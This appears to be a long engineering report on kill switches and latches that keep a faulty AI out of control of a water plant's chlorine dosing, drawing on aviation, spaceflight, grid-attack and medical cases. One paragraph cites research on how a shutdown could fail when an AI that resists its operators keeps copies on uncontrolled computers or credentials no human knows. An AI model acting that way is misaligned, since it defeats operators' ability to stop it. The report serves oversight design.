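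In the board's view, the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". Restarting the unit would not have helped, because it could not recalculate the rocket's orientation in flight. The designers had prepared for random hardware faults, where a working backup can take over, but both units contained the same design error. The board noted that "two still healthy critical units of equipment" were switched off, although their computers could have continued to supply their best estimates. It recommended that no sensor ever stop sending best-effort data and that errors, where feasible, affect only the task in which they occur. The European Space Agency's corrective measures, listed in *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report*, therefore include "no processor shutdown" when the unit detects a fault.

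Nothing on the rocket could replace the inertial units, but the water plant's operators can choose a dose themselves, so the accident is not a general argument against kill switches. It does show that a second copy of the same software does not protect against a design error, and this applies at least as strongly to two copies of one learned model. The comparison is also weaker because Ariane's software detected its error and stopped, while a learned system can produce a wrong target without triggering an error. The board's advice about sensors matters most where an AI supplies measurements as well as decisions.

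### Other functions that depend on the AI

An owner who buys an AI to choose chlorine doses may later use it for other jobs. The water plant's AI might also estimate how much chlorine the river water will consume, which the laboratory can measure only every few hours. It might also filter the alarms, showing operators about 20 of the 200 the plant generates each day.

If the trip removes only the AI's control of the dose, the operators still rely on the AI. They choose targets by hand, but they base them on the AI's estimate, which may contain the same error as the targets they have just rejected. The AI may also be suppressing the alarm that would reveal the error. This partial removal is hard to notice because the screens look normal and the controller correctly shows that a person is setting the dose.

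Removing the AI from everything also removes the estimate and leaves the operators with all 200 alarms, about one every seven minutes, just as they take over the dosing. Another program that needs the estimate, for instance to decide when to wash the filters, may stop or continue with the last value it received. There may be no record of the connection, particularly if a contractor added it years after the AI was installed.

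The owner therefore needs a list of everything that uses the AI's output, as CISA also recommends in its guidance on AI in operational technology. Each item needs a substitute that works without the AI. For the alarms, this could be a fixed list of the thirty most important ones, which an engineer has ranked in advance. For the river water, it could be a table of typical chlorine demand by season and temperature. The table would be less accurate than the AI on most days, but an operator could see where its numbers came from. If no substitute exists, the screen should show the value as missing. Leaving an old estimate on the screen would be more dangerous, because operators could mistake it for a current one.

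There is a case for leaving the AI's estimate on the screen, clearly marked, when the alternative is no information, in line with the Ariane board's advice about best-effort data. But the operators have just removed the AI because someone or something judged it unreliable, and a displayed number tends to influence people even with a warning beside it. Keeping the estimate makes most sense after a withdrawal or a network fault, if a local copy can still produce it, and least sense after a trip caused by wrong doses.

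### A second copy takes over

Owners often run important software on two computers, so that the second takes over when the first stops responding. If a kill switch cuts the first computer's power, the program that manages the changeover treats this as a crash and starts the second copy. The kill switch and the changeover program have both worked as designed, but the second copy reads the same faulty sensor and resumes raising the dose, perhaps within seconds.

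Copies of the AI can also exist where the plant's staff cannot reach them. Colgan and colleagues say that one reason a developer's shutdown of a model might fail is that copies may already be running on computers the developer does not control. They add that an AI agent might hold credentials no human knows about, and that a single missed network path can defeat a disconnection. Their scenario involves an AI resisting its operators, but poor record-keeping can leave the same gaps in an ordinary plant. For example, a test version that an engineer forgot to disconnect could still have permission to send targets.

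Cutting the AI off at the controller solves most of the problem of multiple copies, because the controller can reject targets from all of them. After a trip, the controller should accept targets only from the operators' own station, since a flag that blocks one named computer will let a copy on a second computer through. This still fails if a copy can send targets through the operators' station, as it might if the AI normally fills in the dose on their screen.

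### Attackers who use the switch

Anyone who can operate the switch that removes a faulty AI can also use it to remove a working one. Poland's railways have a radio signal that stops nearby trains in an emergency, and Security Affairs' *Poland’s authorities investigate a hacking attack on country’s railways* describes it as quite easy to fake. On 29 August 2023, unauthorised signals stopped 25 trains in four regions, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023). No AI was involved. The trains and their brakes were working properly, and the attackers needed only the emergency stop signal to halt them.

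Accounts of the harm differ. Security Affairs cites media reports that an earlier incident near Szczecin stopped at least 20 trains and paralysed traffic for hours. Ireneusz Merchel, the head of the company that runs the network, said in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń Radio Stop zajmie polskim liniom kolejowym jeszcze rok* that the dispatcher and driver check whether the signal was genuine, and that if it was not, the train moves on within minutes. In both accounts, the damage was limited because staff could reverse the stop. If a false signal at the water plant led to three weeks of manual dosing, the disruption would last about 6,000 times as long as a five-minute train delay.

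Attackers can sometimes send commands to a system as well as stop it. CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* warns of weak authentication in the radio link between the front and rear of trains in the United States. Someone within radio range could send false brake commands that cause a sudden stop or make the brakes fail. CISA knew of no attacks that had used the weakness.

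Stronger authentication helps protect a remote switch against false signals, but it adds ways for a genuine trip to fail. An operator may forget a code, or the server that checks it may be down because of the same fault that affected the AI. A button in the control room needs no code if the door is locked and staff are present, although an intruder or a disgruntled employee could still press it. The water plant could therefore let a remote signal cause only a resettable trip, and reserve the permanent one for a person on site. An attacker on the network could then interrupt the AI repeatedly, but could not keep it out for weeks with one false message. However, a plant with nobody on site at night could not make a reversion permanent until someone arrived.

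## How the reversion is made permanent

To keep the AI cut off at the water plant's controller, the latch has to record that a trip has happened and keep that record through power cuts, restarts and software updates. Any of these could easily occur during weeks of manual dosing.

### Where the latch keeps its memory

A latch can record a trip in the position of a mechanical part, in a relay, in software, or in a part that the trip destroys.

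| Latch | After a power cut | After a restart of the controller | After a software update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical lockout | holds | holds | holds |
| Relay that feeds its own coil | depends on the wiring | holds if the relay keeps its supply | holds |
| Software record in working memory | gone | gone | gone |
| Software record in permanent storage | holds | holds if the program reads it in time | may vanish |
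| Destroyed part, such as a fuse | holds | holds | holds |

A mechanical latch is the easiest to trust, because anyone can see its position. Power companies use such latches in lockout relays, which stay tripped, even without electricity, until someone turns a handle.

An ordinary relay springs back when its coil loses power. To make it latch, a designer feeds the coil through one of the relay's own contacts, so that the relay keeps itself closed once it has closed. At the water plant, this circuit could hold the AI's permission to send targets. A trip or a power cut would open the relay, and it would stay open, even after the power returned, until someone pressed a reset button to feed the coil. If the designer used the same circuit to hold the lockout instead, a power cut would release it and the AI would be back in control when the power returned, but no test that left the power on would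 reveal this difference.

Software records have a similar weakness. A record in permanent storage survives a restart, but the program has to read it before accepting the first target. An update can erase the record or change where the program looks for it. Vehicle regulators have dealt with a mild form of this problem. *UN R176* (2025), a page on the vehicle-rules tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, describes an amendment prompted by settings that may return to their defaults when a vehicle's battery is disconnected.

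Storing a permission for the AI to run is safer than storing a prohibition, because the AI then stays locked out if the memory is erased. But a record erased by a power cut does not show whether the AI had tripped or was working normally. If the controller treats a blank record as a trip, every such power cut may lead to weeks of manual dosing. If it lets the operator restore the AI, an operator who is tired of manual dosing can defeat the latch by cutting the power. The plant can avoid this choice by adding a mechanical lockout, whose position still shows whether the AI had tripped.

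A latch that destroys a part lasts only until someone replaces the part. If a trip at the plant blew a fuse in the AI's cable, a technician with a spare could restore the connection in a minute, so someone would have to control access to the spares and the cabinet. Some computer chips contain microscopic fuses that can't be replaced without replacing the whole chip. In either case, nobody can test the fuse that will be relied on, because the test would blow it.

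### Who may reset a latch

Four sets of rules show how engineers have handled latching in other fields. ISO 13850 covers emergency stops on machines. IEC 61511 (International Electrotechnical Commission) covers safety instrumented systems in process plants. IEEE 603 (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers) covers reactor protection, and the NRC has written it into its regulations. Regulation 157 of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself on a motorway but the driver must be ready to take over. Only Regulation 157 deals with systems likely to contain learned components.

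| Rule | What stays latched | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13850 | the stop command | a person releases the same button by hand |
| IEC 61511 | the safe state of the process | a reset, unless the plant's own safety specification provides otherwise |
| IEEE 603 | the protective action | an operator deliberately returns the system to normal |
| Regulation 157 | the "off" state after the car has brought itself to a stop | the driver starts a new run cycle and switches the system on |

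The machinery rule requires a person to go to the button that someone pressed, where they are more likely to see whether anyone is still in danger. The standard also forbids a button that can latch without sending the stop command, because workers could then see a latched button beside a running machine. The water plant needs the same link between its "AI removed" light and the contact that removes the AI.

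In process plants, a latch is necessary partly because a successful trip often removes the condition that triggered it. When the plant's safety trip closes the dosing valve, the chlorine level falls until the sensor no longer detects an overdose. Without a latch, the valve would then reopen and the cycle would repeat. This reasoning also applies well to AI. After a justified reversion, good readings show that the operators are dosing correctly, but they are no evidence that the AI would now do the same.

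A reactor's protection system has to carry out several steps, such as starting pumps and moving valves, and stopping halfway could be worse than not starting. IEEE 603 therefore requires the sequence to finish even if the original signal clears. The standard does not require each measuring channel to latch. A channel can return to normal on its own without undoing the action it helped start.

Under Regulation 157, if the driver ignores a request to take over, the car waits at least ten seconds and then brakes to a standstill, which UNECE calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. A severe failure can start this manoeuvre immediately. After the manoeuvre, the system switches off, and the driver can reactivate it only after a new engine start or run cycle. If the system instead brakes hard or swerves to avoid a collision, it carries on driving once the danger has passed. UNECE gives no reason for the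 difference, but a plausible one is that avoiding a collision shows the system working as intended, whereas a minimum risk manoeuvre means that either the driver or the equipment has failed. A draft Indian standard, ARAI's *Uniform provisions concerning the approval of vehicles* (2022), repeats the reactivation rule.

This latch may last for less than a minute, because a driver on the hard shoulder can switch the car off and on again. The rule's wording was also ambiguous. The version that took effect in 2023 requires the system to be off by default at each new engine start, except when a stop/start system restarts the engine automatically, but the reactivation rule contains no such exception. On a literal reading, an automatic restart after the manoeuvre might count as a new start and release the latch, although the driver would still have to switch the system on deliberately. Electric cars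 also have no engine to start. British experts proposed technology-neutral wording, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles*, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) records the adoption of new terminology for the system's status after a start.

A related rule, UN Regulation 171, requires the same kind of latch in driver assistance systems, where the driver must keep watching the road. Manufacturers must block the system for the rest of the run cycle if the driver's persistent inattention has caused it to begin an emergency stop more than once. After the driver brakes harder than the system, assistance with speed can resume only after a separate action by the driver, but after the driver accelerates, it resumes by itself.

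Under all four rules in the table, the person on duty can soon end the reversion, so none of them goes far beyond the resettable grade of permanence. They therefore offer little help in deciding how much manual operation to accept in exchange for a longer latch.

A latch tied to the run cycle also depends on somebody being in the driver's seat. In June 2026, a UN forum approved rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) has since circulated a draft regulation, which countries have six months to oppose. In a car with no driver, somebody else would have to decide when a stopped system may start again.

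### The redesigned Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's redesigned 737 MAX has a latch that the pilots cannot release in flight. The software has no learned component. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acts in manual flight when the flaps are up and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is high. The MAX's engines are larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, and without MCAS the control column would feel lighter in these conditions than certification rules allow. A related function, Speed Trim, moves the same stabiliser when the airspeed changes.

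The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains the original fault in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but releasing a switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still falsely high. Each command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds at 0.27 degrees per second. The cycle could repeat each time the pilots corrected the trim. Erroneous sensor data activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

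Boeing's new MCAS software allows one activation for each period of high angle of attack. The trim switches only pause that activation, and MCAS cannot activate again until the angle has fallen well below the threshold. A false reading that stays high can therefore no longer produce repeated commands. This short latch lasts only until the aircraft's own motion releases it.

Two further latches last for the remainder of the flight. One compares the two angle-of-attack sensors:

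| What the flight control computer receives | What it can infer | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| two readings marked valid, no more than 5.5 degrees apart | no clear sign of a fault | uses both readings |
| two readings marked valid, more than 5.5 degrees apart for a set time | one is wrong, but not which | disables MCAS and Speed Trim for the remainder of the flight |
| one reading marked valid and one detected failure | which sensor has failed | keeps both functions, using the other sensor |

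Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. The unit that reads the sensor detects a broken wire or a short circuit and stops marking the data as valid. A bird strike that bends the vane, or a calibration error like the one on the Lion Air aircraft, leaves the circuit intact, so the unit passes on a wrong number as valid.

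A sensor known to be broken has a milder effect than a disagreement because the computer can ignore the broken sensor, and there is no particular reason to distrust the other. When the sensors disagree, the computer cannot identify which one is wrong. The aircraft also needs MCAS to meet the handling rules, so Boeing kept it available where the fault was clear.

The design is weakest after a detected failure, because MCAS again depends on one sensor, as it did in the original design, and the comparison no longer works. The FAA accepts this because it considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because any false activation would be limited to a single command. The probability estimate depends on the failures being independent. The comparison starts only after the pilots have retracted the flaps, so if one circuit failed before then, the software would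 never have compared the sensors on that flight, and a calibration error in the remaining sensor could go unnoticed. The limit on the command would still give some protection even if the probability estimate were wrong.

The other flight-long latch depends on how far the stabiliser has moved, regardless of the sensor readings. The computer compares the stabiliser's current position with its position when MCAS first acted. This reference position resets after one minute with the autopilot on, or after five minutes of manual flight below the angle-of-attack threshold, so unrelated activations hours apart do not add up. If the difference reaches a set limit, the software disables MCAS and Speed Trim for the rest of the flight. The limit leaves the pilots enough control to hold level flight with the column alone. The FAA does not expect this latch to operate, given the other changes.

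The water plant could use both ideas. If one chlorine meter reports an electrical fault, the AI can continue with the other, but if the two meters disagree and neither reports a fault, the plant should remove the AI from control. The plant could also cap the total change the AI can make to the dose between operator checks, which would catch a slow drift even if the meters agreed. The category of detected failure applies less well to the AI itself, because many of a learned model's faults would be like a bent vane, which gives wrong readings without reporting a fault.

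If the latch ends with the flight, the same fault could return on the next one. The redesigned software therefore records a maintenance item when it disables MCAS. A separate monitor compares the stabiliser commands of the two flight control computers. If the monitor trips, it stops the faulty computer's commands and blocks that computer's autopilot, though the other computer's autopilot may still be available. On the ground, a warning light comes on below 30 knots, and the checklist tells the crew not to take off. The light works even if the faulty computer cannot report its own failure.

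### The Space Shuttle's backup software

The Space Shuttle's switch to backup software was one-way for most practical purposes while the crew had no time to reverse it. Four of the Shuttle's computers ran identical primary software during launch and re-entry. A fifth ran a backup program that a different company had written, to guard against an error common to all four. The commander or pilot engaged the backup by pressing a button on the hand controller, and the primary computers then lost control of the vehicle.

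Crews could return to the primary software once in orbit. According to NASA's 1988 reference manual for the Shuttle, this took about two hours, largely because the primary system had to re-establish the orientation of its inertial units. The crew first reloaded the primary computers, then released the backup with a separate switch. The climb to orbit took under nine minutes, so a crew that engaged the backup during launch would have had to stay with it until the engines stopped, though no crew ever needed it in flight.

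The Shuttle's switch transferred control to simpler, independent software, and neither system had a learned component, so the case is of little use for understanding manual operation. Nothing prohibited a reset, but restoring the primary system took longer than the dangerous phase of the flight, so the switch was permanent in practice for that phase. The water plant's reversion could become permanent in the same way if restarting the AI required a week of fresh data, even if the designers had intended it to be resettable.

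### Designs that switch back

The Simplex architecture uses a complex controller that nobody can fully verify and a simple one that engineers trust. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the reasoning in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The complex controller normally runs the system. A decision module watches the system's state and switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller couldn't bring it back to safety. Engineers work out in advance which states are recoverable, using a mathematical model. The method can protect against any error in the complex controller, even if that controller is learned, as long as the model and the measurements are accurate.

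Many versions of Simplex return control to the complex controller once the state is safe again. Suppose the water plant must keep chlorine below 4 milligrams per litre. It checks the level once a minute and switches to a simple fixed-dose controller at 3.0, which leaves room for delays. A faulty AI raises the level by 0.1 a minute. The simple controller lowers it by 0.05 a minute to a target of 2.0 and holds it there.

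| When the AI returns | Length of one cycle | Trips per day | Share of time under the faulty AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| as soon as the level is below 3.0 | 3 minutes | 480 | 33% |
| when the level reaches 2.5 | 15 minutes | 96 | 33% |
| one hour after each trip | 70 minutes | about 21 | 14% |
| never, with a one-way switch | no cycle | 1 | none after the trip |

Every rule in the table keeps chlorine below the limit. Hysteresis, which sets a lower level for returning control to the AI than for removing it, stops the rapid alternation but leaves the AI in control for just as much of the day. A minimum wait, or dwell time, reduces the AI's share because the simple controller can hold the target for a while before the AI returns. Only the one-way switch prevents the faulty AI from regaining control. If the trip was spurious, however, the one-way switch permanently removes a working AI, while the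 reversible designs remove it for an hour or less.

The redesigned 737 MAX also uses hysteresis, in an autopilot change unrelated to the crashes. In certain modes, the autopilot disconnects one second after the stall warning begins. The pilots normally cannot re-engage it until the airspeed rises to the top of a caution band on the display, well above the speed that triggered the disconnection. They can lift the block sooner by selecting a mode that protects the airspeed. UNECE's driver-assistance rules require manufacturers to avoid rapid switching between standby and active control, but let them choose the method.

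Rapid switching can be dangerous even when both controllers are sound. Each may steady the system on its own, yet the jolt at every change can add up faster than either controller removes it. Let V be a measure of how far the system is from its target. Suppose V shrinks at a rate λ under either controller, and a switch can multiply it by at most μ. After one switch and a wait of τ, V is at most μe^(−λτ) times its earlier value. It shrinks overall if

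τ > ln(μ) / λ.

If a switch can double V, and V falls by about 5% a minute, switches need to be at least ln(2)/0.05, or about 14 minutes, apart. The formula assumes that each controller reduces V while it is in control. A faulty AI may increase V, so a dwell time protects against the effects of switching but does not guarantee protection against a faulty AI.

Researchers have adapted Simplex to learned controllers in ways that make switching back more attractive. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan and colleagues, 2020) retrains a neural network while the trusted controller is in charge, using data from around the trip, and then lets the network return. This addresses the main objection to reversible switching, that the same AI comes back with the same fault. But the returning network differs from the one tested before the trip. The method has worked in simulated tasks such as steering a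 rover around obstacles, where a bad return does no harm.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture* (Mehmood and colleagues, 2022) does not require either the complex controller or the fallback controller to be verified. Before each command from the complex controller takes effect, the decision module checks that a safe sequence of fallback commands would still exist afterwards. If the check fails, the module uses the fallback sequence it has already checked. The complex controller can regain control as soon as a later command passes. The approach suits systems with accurate models, such as groups of vehicles avoiding collisions. A water plant may not have a model that predicts how river water will react with chlorine after a flood, and a check based on a wrong model could return control to the AI when it is least reliable.

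A plant can also combine the two kinds of switch by counting trips. It could let the AI return an hour after each trip, but after a third trip in one day, latch it out until an engineer has examined it. In the example above, the faulty AI would reach its third trip in two and a half hours. If a sound AI had one random spurious trip every ten days on average, three would fall on the same day only about once in 18 years. Spurious trips from one bad sensor tend to come in clusters, so the true rate would be higher. Counting makes a permanent reversion depend on a pattern instead of a single reading, but it gives a faulty AI two more chances. That is acceptable for a slow rise in chlorine that the simple controller can reverse, but not where one bad command can destroy the equipment.

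### How latches fail

A latch can be released without anyone noticing. The original MCAS had a version of this fault. When pilots used the trim switch to correct the aircraft, they also re-armed MCAS, and nothing about the action suggested this. Software at the water plant would have the same fault if it cleared the lockout whenever an operator entered a new dose. A reset control should therefore have no other purpose, and the system should record each use. The controller should also sound an alarm whenever it accepts a target from the AI while its trip record is still set, since this can happen only if part of the latch has failed.

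The opposite failure is latching on a brief glitch. The usual remedy is to require the fault to persist, which is why the 737 MAX sensors must disagree for a set time. However, a timer that restarts at every good reading can miss an intermittent fault altogether. The monitor that compares the aircraft's two flight control computers uses a counter that rises while they disagree and falls while they agree, and it trips when the count reaches one second. If the counter rises and falls at the same speed, a signal that is wrong two-thirds of the time would trip the monitor after about three seconds, whereas a simple timer might never trip.

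Filtering cannot remove glitches that come from ordinary differences between two healthy units. When Boeing flew the updated software, a warning light came on because the two flight control computers were working from slightly different input data. Boeing revised the software so that the standby computer used more of the active computer's data, which reduced nuisance trips. Sharing data also makes the two computers less independent, so Boeing added another monitor to detect corruption in one of the shared signals.

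A latch can also lock out the wrong function, or more functions than the operators realise. On the 737 MAX, a disagreement about the angle of attack disables both Speed Trim and MCAS, but the warning light reads only SPEED TRIM FAIL. FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), an independent review, required the checklist for this light to cover both functions before the aircraft could return to service. The same light can also appear before landing after a detected sensor failure, when both functions still work, so the crew cannot tell from the light alone which functions they have lost.

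At the water plant, a careless design might latch the conventional controller out of automatic mode instead of blocking the AI's targets. The operators would then have to adjust the valve themselves for weeks, although the controller was working properly. Or the latch might exclude the AI correctly but leave the faulty chlorine meter in service. The controller would keep adjusting the valve based on the meter's readings, and the dose would stay wrong even with the AI locked out.

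## Whether people can run the system by hand

If a latch keeps the AI out for three weeks, the water plant's operators must choose about 500 chlorine doses by hand, one an hour. They have to take control soon after the trip, work out what the process is doing, and then keep it running day and night. They may manage one of these tasks and fail at another. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cars, a conventional autopilot and ordinary industrial computers, so it shows more about people than about AI.

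### Taking over within seconds

Researchers have measured takeovers most often in cars that drive themselves until a person has to intervene. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured the time from a warning, or the appearance of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean was 2.72 seconds, and the means for the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

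The circumstances matter a good deal. The table gives average differences from studies that compared two conditions directly.

| Circumstance | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| more time available before the hazard | 1.35 s longer |
| holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s longer |
| eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s longer |
| a warning, compared with none | 0.58 s shorter |
| second takeover in the same experiment | 1.00 s shorter |
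| warning by sound or vibration instead of by sight alone | 1.41 s shorter |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of warning each come from five or fewer studies. The effect of available time suggests that some drivers take over slowly by choice. Drivers took 2.25 seconds on average in very urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in relaxed ones, and the longest mean takeover time came from an experiment that gave them a 60-second countdown.

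A designer cannot allow only the average of 2.72 seconds, because about half of drivers may need longer. The standard deviation of 1.45 measures the spread between experiments, not between drivers, so it doesn't show how much longer they may need. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers could take much longer than the means suggest. If individual times followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 2.7 seconds and a standard deviation half as large, about one driver in 80 would need more than 7 seconds and one in 760 more than 10. Less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver and 10 seconds is probably adequate, according to earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss. UNECE's lane-keeping rules set a similar wait of 10 seconds.

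Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and drivers in a simulator cannot be hurt in a crash. Takeover time is also a poor measure of success, because a driver can grab the wheel after one second and still swerve into a barrier. A few seconds' delay hardly matters at the water plant, because the conventional controller keeps dosing while the operator walks to the desk. It does matter where an AI controls the equipment directly, so the fallback there has to keep the system safe for as long as the slowest plausible operator needs to take over.

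### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The aircraft crashed, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation bureau (BEA), reconstructs the flight almost second by second. The aircraft's automation did not use machine learning.

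When the measured speeds stopped making sense, the autopilot disconnected, followed within seconds by the automatic thrust control. The copilot who was flying said "I have the controls" almost immediately, which was a fast takeover by the standard of the driving studies.

At the same moment, the A330's flight control computers switched to a different control law, the set of rules they use to translate the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Normal law limits the aircraft's pitch and bank and prevents a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The reduced version that replaced it, alternate 2B, warns of a stall but does not prevent one. The aircraft also responded more directly to sideways movements of the stick, which the copilot was not used to at that altitude.

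| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | the copilot takes control and soon pulls the nose up |
| 11 s | the other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | the airspeed on the left display becomes correct again |
| 46 s | the stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds, while the copilot keeps pulling the nose up |
| 1 min 37 s | the captain returns from a rest break; the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
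| 4 min 23 s | the aircraft hits the sea |

The crew quickly noticed the missing speeds but never connected them with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. That procedure calls for setting a known pitch and thrust, which requires no airspeed reading. The second copilot noticed the climb and asked several times for a descent, but the pilot flying never lowered the nose enough. BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds and found that, without any pilot input, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left but hardly changed altitude. The bureau's director, Jean-Paul Troadec, attributed the accident above all to "the crew losing situation awareness", according to Flight Safety Foundation.

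The displays and the stall warning made the situation harder to understand. The fault screen reported the loss of the autopilot and the change of control law, among other things, but no message identified the airspeed as the problem. Two guidance bars, which show pilots how to move the stick to follow the automation's plan, disappeared and came back several times. For most of the stall warning, they were set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Later, the angle of the wing became so extreme that the computers rejected the measurements and the warning stopped. When the copilot finally lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the measurements became valid and the warning began again.

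The control law never returned to normal on this flight, although the cause of the change cleared within about a minute. BEA also studied 13 similar losses of airspeed readings on A330s and the closely related A340. Alternate law lasted until the end of the flight in 12 of them and was temporary in the other. However, crews could switch the autopilot back on once enough of the speed readings agreed. They did so in seven of the 13 cases, and in two of those the speeds agreed but were wrong.

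A quicker return to normal law might have saved Air France 447, since normal law would have resisted the copilot's pull. But the two cases in which the wrong speeds matched each other show why a designer might hesitate to restore protections that rely on those speeds. BEA puts both the crew's actions and the loss of the protections in the chain of events, so the accident does not settle whether the latch was a mistake. It shows that a reversion can remove several kinds of help at once, including some that people need more when flying by hand.

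The other 13 crews all kept their aircraft within its limits, and most stayed within about 1,000 feet of their original altitude. None of them applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure either, and four did not identify the problem. Most coped by holding a steady cruising attitude or descending a little. The equivalent at a water plant would be to hold a moderate, known dose while taking samples, which is easier to defend than repeatedly correcting the dose based on an unchecked reading.

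### Working by hand for weeks

The Ukrainian power grid is one of the few well-documented cases of prolonged manual operation. On 23 December 2015, attackers entered the control systems of three electricity distribution companies and opened breakers at more than 50 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), operators took their remote-control systems offline and sent engineers to the substations, and power was back within six hours. More than two months later, staff were still running the substations by hand.

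The Ukrainian power companies had little choice but to operate by hand, because the attackers had installed faulty software on the small devices that connected the control rooms to the breakers, and nobody could repair it. For each device, the reversion to manual control could end only when the device was replaced. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the effect on the country's power system as low, since few customers lost power and the outage was short. The companies probably saw it as high or critical, and they continued to run their networks under constraints after restoring power.

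Manual operation worked partly because the equipment was old. E&E News reports that the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era, and quotes a US official crediting the crews who "got in trucks and knew where to go". Manual operation also needed working telephones, which the attackers had anticipated. They flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls and scheduled the backup power for a telephone system to switch off. A plant that plans for manual operation should therefore check that its radios and telephones do not depend on the network it may have to disconnect.

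Manual control can quickly require a large staff. A post that must be filled 24 hours a day takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. Keeping one person at each of 50 substations around the clock would take 210 people. Travelling crews need far fewer people but may take time to reach a fault. Marty Edwards, who led the US government's industrial cybersecurity team, told E&E News that manual control is easier for a company with staff in one small region than for one spread across several states.

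Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, had to work by hand on a larger scale. On 19 March 2019, ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attackers can demand payment, spread through its computers. The BBC later reported that it hit 22,000 computers at 170 sites, that staff used pen and paper, and that some long-retired workers came back to help run production lines the old way. According to Hydro's statements at the time, its smelters kept running with more manual work, but output at its extrusion business, which shapes aluminium to customers' orders, fell to about half the normal level. Within a week, extrusion output had recovered to 70–80% of normal, except at one unit that remained almost at a standstill.

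Hydro estimated the cost at 300–350 million kroner for the first week and 550–650 million (roughly $65–75 million) for the first half of 2019. These figures include lost production and computer repairs as well as the extra labour of working manually. Roughly half of the cost fell in the first week. The water plant's difficulties might follow a similar pattern, with the worst in the first few shifts, before operators have relearned the job and found the gaps in the paper instructions.

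These cases show that people can keep large systems running for weeks without their usual computers. They are weaker evidence that people could do so after handing decisions to an AI, because neither company lost an AI. In Ukraine, people had always decided which breakers to open and close, and the attack took away their remote control of them. Hydro's workers lost recipes, orders and records, but many still knew the production process. Operators who have spent five years watching an AI choose doses may not know what dose to set, even if every pump and valve works.

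### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable. But designers can automate only what they understand well enough, so the operator keeps the parts that were too difficult to automate. The operator also gets the new job of watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

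Bainbridge argued that people are badly suited both to monitoring an automated system and to taking over from it. They cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. They also lose the skill they need to take over, because physical skill fades without use and people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Taking over is also harder than ordinary operation, since something has usually gone wrong by then. Operators of the most reliable automation may therefore need the most training, because they rarely control the process by hand.

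The argument also explains why experienced operators need time. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how it was behaving. An operator who takes over suddenly has had no such preparation and can act only on minimal information. At the water plant, the operator may know the current dose but not that the river has been warming for three days, or that the AI has been compensating.

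Bainbridge wrote about conventional process control. A learned system probably makes part of the problem worse, because operators cannot study its rules to learn how to run the process. If the AI kept the chlorine level very steady, the owner may also have chosen a lower average dose, which leaves less margin for error. The operators would then take over a plant that is harder to run by hand than the one their predecessors ran.

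In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator while varying the amount of automation available. The pilots' hand-flying was somewhat rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. The group was small, but the results suggest that a reversion plan should cover diagnosis at least as thoroughly as working the controls.

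### Colonoscopy after AI

The most direct evidence about AI comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it.

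Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. In the later period, the centres used AI for some patients and not for others.

| Examinations | Patients | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
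| without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
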